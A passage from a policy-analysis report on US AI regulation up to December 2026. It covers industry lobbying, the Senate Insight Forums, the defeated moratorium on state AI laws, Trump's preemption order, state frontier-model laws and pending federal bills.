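These principles would have covered the Hugging Face incident because they apply to unreleased models. The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in AI development by giving researchers time to study each new model before it helps build its successor. It would not delay the sale of the new model.

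Two further proposals address some of the criticism. Townhall had complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. In November he proposed that companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every rule. He also wanted federal law to be a minimum in most areas, so that states could go further. Most large technology companies want the opposite, so this request suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to reduce its legal costs.

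The suspicion that regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors is harder to dismiss. The rules would exempt small start-ups but not companies near the frontier. Townhall put Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, which is probably close enough for the rules to apply. A rule that lets officials stop a release would especially restrict open models, since a developer can't recall one after publishing it. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to prefer its own voluntary accord, and Anthropic may have had one to prefer a law.

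Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar of Texas replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger TheZvi considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", though he noted that Amodei had presented the five principles as a minimum. Amodei rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

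Trump had already dismissed calls for regulation, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the White House to be unreceptive to any bill. The administration had not turned any of the five principles into a binding rule by early December.

### Which companies got what they wanted

| Who asked | What they wanted | Result by early December 2026 |
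|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing and power to block dangerous models | Voluntary tests and audits |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules and a strong testing centre | Voluntary tests and audits; the White House gained more control over the centre |
| Meta and Nvidia | Light regulation and an accord that companies could draft | Trump signed the accord |
| Sacks | No body that approves models | The draft order for one stalled |
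| 28 groups from left and right | Publication of the testing framework | No known publication |

The White House's answer favored Zuckerberg and Huang most. Anthropic and OpenAI got outside audits only as promises, not as a binding rule, although they build some of the most capable models and had spent record amounts on lobbying. This is strong evidence against the simple form of the capture theory, in which the leading developers get the policy they ask for. It also shows that a safety group can have the support of two leading developers and still not get a binding rule.

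The theory is more plausible in a narrower form, in which any large company may be able to block a rule it opposes, while companies that want a rule need almost the whole industry behind them. That would explain the weaker order in June, the stalled draft in August and an accord mild enough for six companies to sign. Supporters of the theory could also argue that Anthropic and OpenAI pressed their case less hard in private, as earlier research on AI lobbying would suggest, but there is no good public evidence of this. The narrower theory must also explain why officials would listen to Meta rather than Anthropic, and the simplest explanation is that Trump already agreed with Meta.

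For the same reason, the autumn offers the best evidence so far that light regulation is a considered choice. If it is, we would expect officials to stand by the policy when companies complain, and they did. But officials can sincerely believe in light regulation without having compared it with alternatives such as mandatory audits, and the administration did little to show that it had made the comparison. It never published the draft order for a self-regulatory body or its reasons for dropping it, and the head of a regulated company drafted the policy that Trump chose instead.

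Safety groups seem to have had more influence inside the companies than in the White House. Encode AI supported the employees' letter, and Amodei proposed METR as an evaluator. Six companies promised the president outside audits, which the Future of Life Institute had been requesting for three years. The groups deserve some credit for making the idea familiar. But the summer's accidents had also given the companies their own reasons to want audits, and there is no evidence that any group had access to the people who wrote the accord.

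The timing fits the view that crises matter more than advocacy. Safety groups had been making similar requests since 2023, but the accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation and about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. As expected on this view, the president acted before Congress and used a weak instrument. But the difficulty of passing a law can't explain this weakness, because Biden had required frontier developers to report to the government without a new statute, and Trump could have tried to do the same.

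## Blocking and passing AI laws in Congress

Outside groups can look for allies among 535 members of Congress, while at the White House they have to win over one president who dislikes regulation. In 2025 they helped defeat two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, but by December 2026 they had not won a federal law that put safety duties on frontier developers.

### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

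In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, decided that ordinary committee hearings weren't enough for AI and promised "Insight Forums". He and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young hosted nine that autumn, all closed to the press and public. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, counted 165 guests. One of them, the head of an AI company, thought the secrecy helped because no senator was performing for the cameras.

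The guest list drew criticism from the start. Lazzaro describes the first forum as a gathering of technology executives such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, although the heads of the AFL-CIO and the Leadership Conference also attended. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised their hands.

Later forums were more mixed. The second included both Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to VentureBeat. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, found that 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from unions. The last forum, on national security, was among the least balanced. Of its 21 guests, two came from civil-liberties groups and one from a union, while many of the rest worked for defence and technology companies.

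The eighth forum was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI leading to catastrophe. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group that has long warned about superhuman AI, said at least 10%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Miller that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the answer.

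The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy roadmap in May 2024. They wanted non-defence spending on AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, but left most regulation to the Senate's committees. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they asked the committees to work out when the government should require dangerous models to be evaluated before release. The Future of Life Institute (2024) wanted Congress to require assessments, audits and licences. It warned that waiting for the committees could delay a law until it was too late to help.

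Civil-rights and consumer groups were mostly harsher. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes a response from Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who called the forums "a stalling tactic". The law professor Spencer Overton found the word "bias" only three times in the roadmap, including twice in the appendix. Axios (2024) reported that several groups published a "shadow report" accusing the senators of putting industry "in the driver's seat". IBM's chief executive, however, praised the roadmap.

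Little of it became law. The senators had supported considering a bill on intimate images published without consent, and Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on that subject in 2025. It did not require evaluations of frontier models or approve anything like $32 billion a year, the recommendation technology companies had most reason to like. Senator John Hickenlooper, who had attended the last forum, admitted in November 2026 that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

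Safety groups gained access through the forums, and the senators acknowledged their concerns in the roadmap. The groups got no further because the senators had agreed on a list of subjects rather than the text of a law.

### The ten-year moratorium

State legislatures were more active on AI than Congress. By mid-2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws to Trump's large tax and spending bill.

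The bill was moving under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Reconciliation is meant for taxes and spending, so a plain ban on state laws might not have qualified. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to broadband funding. Under the version his committee released on 5 June, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new funds.

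The moratorium had powerful supporters. It was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents had little in common:

| Opponents | What they did | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|---|
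| State legislators | Members from all 50 states signed a letter | Their power to respond to new problems |
| State attorneys general | 40 objected | Consumer laws that they enforce |
| Republican governors | 17 objected | Their states' authority |
| Child-safety groups | Campaigned and helped to organise letters | Laws on chatbots and social media |
| Music industry | Pressed for laws against AI copies of singers | Artists' voices and likenesses |
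| Safety groups | Campaigned and helped to organise letters | State laws on frontier models |

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws, including certain protections for children and artists. More than 130 organisations objected that the new version still threatened those protections. The agreement collapsed during an all-night session, and Blackburn joined the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

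The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and other supporters of the moratorium presumably did the same. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, opponents needed only four Republicans to defeat it.

### Who moved the votes

No one seems to have studied what persuaded those Republicans, so the evidence comes mainly from their own explanations and from reporters. Axios (2025) found that Republicans objected mainly because their states already had valuable AI laws and because the moratorium put popular internet grants at risk. Governors and attorneys general were well placed to make both points because they could tell their own senators what their state would lose.

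Blackburn said the compromise could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Child-safety groups and the music industry had campaigned on behalf of the first two. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect singers from AI imitations of their voices, and Blackburn had helped write a federal bill on the same subject. In March 2026 she put both that bill and the Kids Online Safety Act into her own draft AI law, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Her interest in both causes therefore seems to have been sincere, and it began before the fight over the moratorium.

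Alliance for the Future, which was on the losing side, acknowledged in *After Reconciliation* that some lawmakers feared the moratorium would stop states from protecting minors online, but argued that the text already preserved general child-welfare laws. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in her statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

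None of these explanations involves biological weapons or a loss of human control. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, came closest to a safety group's argument when she said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. But she also called the moratorium a pause in federalism, which was the governors' argument. MeriTalk reported that Greene had voted for the bill without noticing the moratorium, then threatened to vote against it if the moratorium stayed. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, so Republican leaders had to take her threat seriously.

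Safety groups probably had more influence as organisers. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for safeguards on advanced AI, worked on the letter from state legislators with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. The lead signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota, whom a Republican senator could not easily dismiss as doomers. Many state legislators would have defended their own powers anyway, but the organisers helped them do it together and before the vote.

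### The second attempt and the president's order

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, this time hoping to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea. Senator Ed Markey urged Democrats in a public letter to oppose the whole defence bill if it included a moratorium. A group of 280 state legislators, 103 of them Republicans, also wrote to Congress, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Congress passed the defence bill in December without the moratorium.

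Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress. He signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that month. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he told agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and restrict some broadband funding for states that had them.
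- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states whose laws conflicted with the administration's policy.

The broadband condition was much like the one the Senate had removed in July, but it drew on a $42.5 billion programme instead of $500 million in new money. Outside groups had defeated the proposal twice in Congress but could not stop the president from trying a version of it.

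Child-safety groups may still have limited the order. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sacks said the administration would not target state laws that protect children online. He made no such promise about laws on frontier models. This difference fits the evidence from July that child-safety groups had more influence on Republicans than groups worried about catastrophic risk did.

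Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Only Congress could settle the matter, and Trump's order had also told his advisers to draft a proposal for lawmakers. The resulting framework, which the White House released in March 2026, asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws. It also made requests that might win over some earlier opponents, including protecting children, respecting intellectual property and preventing a surge in electricity costs, according to the Associated Press. The framework offered much less to anyone who wanted binding safety duties on frontier developers.

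Nonprofits argued on both sides. A coalition letter published by Americans for Prosperity (2026) in January supported a temporary override to give Congress time to write a national law. In March, Independent Women (2026) and other groups praised Trump's framework. On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and many child-safety groups, including foundations set up by parents whose children had died, joined a February letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They timed it for the thirtieth anniversary of Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over users' posts. The parents saw that law as a warning against protecting a young industry too early.

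### The state laws at stake

Safety groups had reason to fight preemption because their main legislative successes were in the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Encode and the Secure AI Project were among its official sponsors, a role California allows outside groups to take. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so the groups settled for less than they first wanted.

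New York's RAISE Act is similar. Once legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026 "a warning shot to us all". The statement came from the sponsors of the California and New York laws and a similar law in Illinois. A broad federal override could cancel all three laws even if Congress had no replacement ready.

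### Trading state laws for federal rules

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The 269-page draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but states could still regulate how people use it. In return, the largest frontier developers would have federal duties.

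According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft would cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. They would have to publish safety plans, disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also write the Commerce Department's testing centre into law and give it $300 million over three years, about ten times its current budget.

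Some of the draft's provisions came from state law. The draft has the same revenue threshold as California's law and, like that law, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Safety groups had helped pass the California law, so they influenced the federal draft indirectly. The draft went further than California on audits, which California doesn't require.

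A safety group still complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Accepting the draft would also have meant giving up existing state laws in exchange for transparency and audit duties that would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Opponents concentrated on Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, including Encode and Public Citizen, collected thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. More than 200 state legislators also opposed the override. Trahan and Obernolte had written a related bill, the FRONTIER Act. In November Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

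This is some of the better evidence that outside groups changed a federal proposal. They had asked Trahan to drop a specific clause, and a few months later she was doing roughly that. But Democrats had won both chambers in the meantime, so she also had less need to compromise with Republicans. The bill may lose its Republican support, since Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

### The September letter and the Senate talks

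In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-September Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. A safety group could have supported the first two provisions and opposed the third. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that the senators also disagreed about how far the bill should go.

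On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, made three main demands:

1. The government, and not the companies, should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluators should have to examine advanced models, including before a company uses them internally.
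3. Federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The groups presented these as the least they would accept. They did not ask for a pause or for licences, which the Future of Life Institute, a signatory, had previously wanted. Other signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

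The governors, attorneys general and musicians who had opposed the moratorium were not on the list. The only elected official on it was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The organisers may not have asked the others, and some governors would probably have liked the third demand. But governors can oppose a ban on state laws without wanting federal audits of frontier models.

The letter also came late. The day it appeared, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to pass anything before the midterm elections was almost gone. Two weeks later, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that he was frustrated and that a committee could take up a bill only after the election, if at all.

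### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Legislators had many other proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes most of those in the table. None had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require incident reports and independent audits; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June, with 11 co-sponsors by November; Trahan is rewriting it |
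| Senate draft | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models; override state laws | Talks stalled in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; let Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to press for it in the new Congress |
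| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell (D) | Set enforceable standards; require independent audits before release and incident reports | An outline |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D) | Let people sue developers for certain harms caused by AI; leave state law in place | A discussion draft |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties | Planned |

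The midterms changed which of these proposals could get a hearing. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz had controlled the agenda. Her framework and a House draft on developers' liability came out on the same day in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House. Lau and colleagues reported that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation.

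The elections made preemption less likely, but it is less clear that they made federal safety duties more likely. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* says Congress is now far less likely to override state AI laws, because most Democrats want federal rules to be a minimum. It also says Trump's veto and the Senate's 60-vote requirement could still cause gridlock. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, WFTV reported.

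From January, Democrats can hold hearings, demand documents and summon executives without Trump's support. Senior House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies don't have to comply with the request, but a committee chair can follow it with a subpoena. Safety groups could therefore get some of the information they want without a new law, although Congress could not use a hearing to require audits or block a model.

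At a conference on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year override of state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association wanted one consistent standard, partly because small companies struggle with many different ones. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. All three thought AI needed more oversight, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

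### Why blocking was easier than passing

Opponents of the moratorium could defeat it without agreeing on why they opposed it. A governor could oppose it to protect state power, a singer to protect their voice and a safety group to protect the RAISE Act. Supporters of a frontier-model law, by contrast, have to agree on which companies it covers, who audits them, who can block a release and what happens to state laws. They don't even agree on the aim. The groups behind the September letter wanted standards and evaluations, while a new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development.

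The moratorium would also have taken away laws that attorneys general were already using, and states might have lost broadband money. A federal safety law, by contrast, would mainly prevent accidents that haven't happened, so people can't tell whether they would benefit from it.

The groups succeeded partly because veto points in Congress stop most proposals. The moratorium would have changed existing policy, so its opponents started with an advantage. Still, it got further than most failed proposals, passing the House with support from the White House and some of the country's largest companies. Without organised opposition, the compromise between Blackburn and Cruz might well have survived.

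The industry has the same advantage when safety groups want a new law. Congress neither overrode state laws, as Microsoft and Meta wanted, nor required audits, as safety groups wanted. Because each side can often block what the other wants, Obernolte and Trahan tried to give both sides something in one bill. The safety groups' third demand in September ruled out most versions of that exchange. The demand may have protected California's law but prevented a federal one.

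The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that advocates can also pass a law. Its main Senate sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, who later failed to agree on AI safety. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude images of them campaigned for the bill, as did the First Lady, and companies including Meta supported it. The bill addressed a single harm and did not require anyone to give up state AI laws.

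Civil-liberties groups tried to change the TAKE IT DOWN Act, warning that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would remove lawful images and that people could abuse the complaints system. They failed, so outside groups don't always find it easier to block a bill than to pass one. Outside groups had the help of Republican governors and a Republican senator when they blocked the moratorium, but critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act faced both parties, the White House and much of the industry.

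A law on frontier models would also have most voters and some large companies behind it, but not the president or a united industry.
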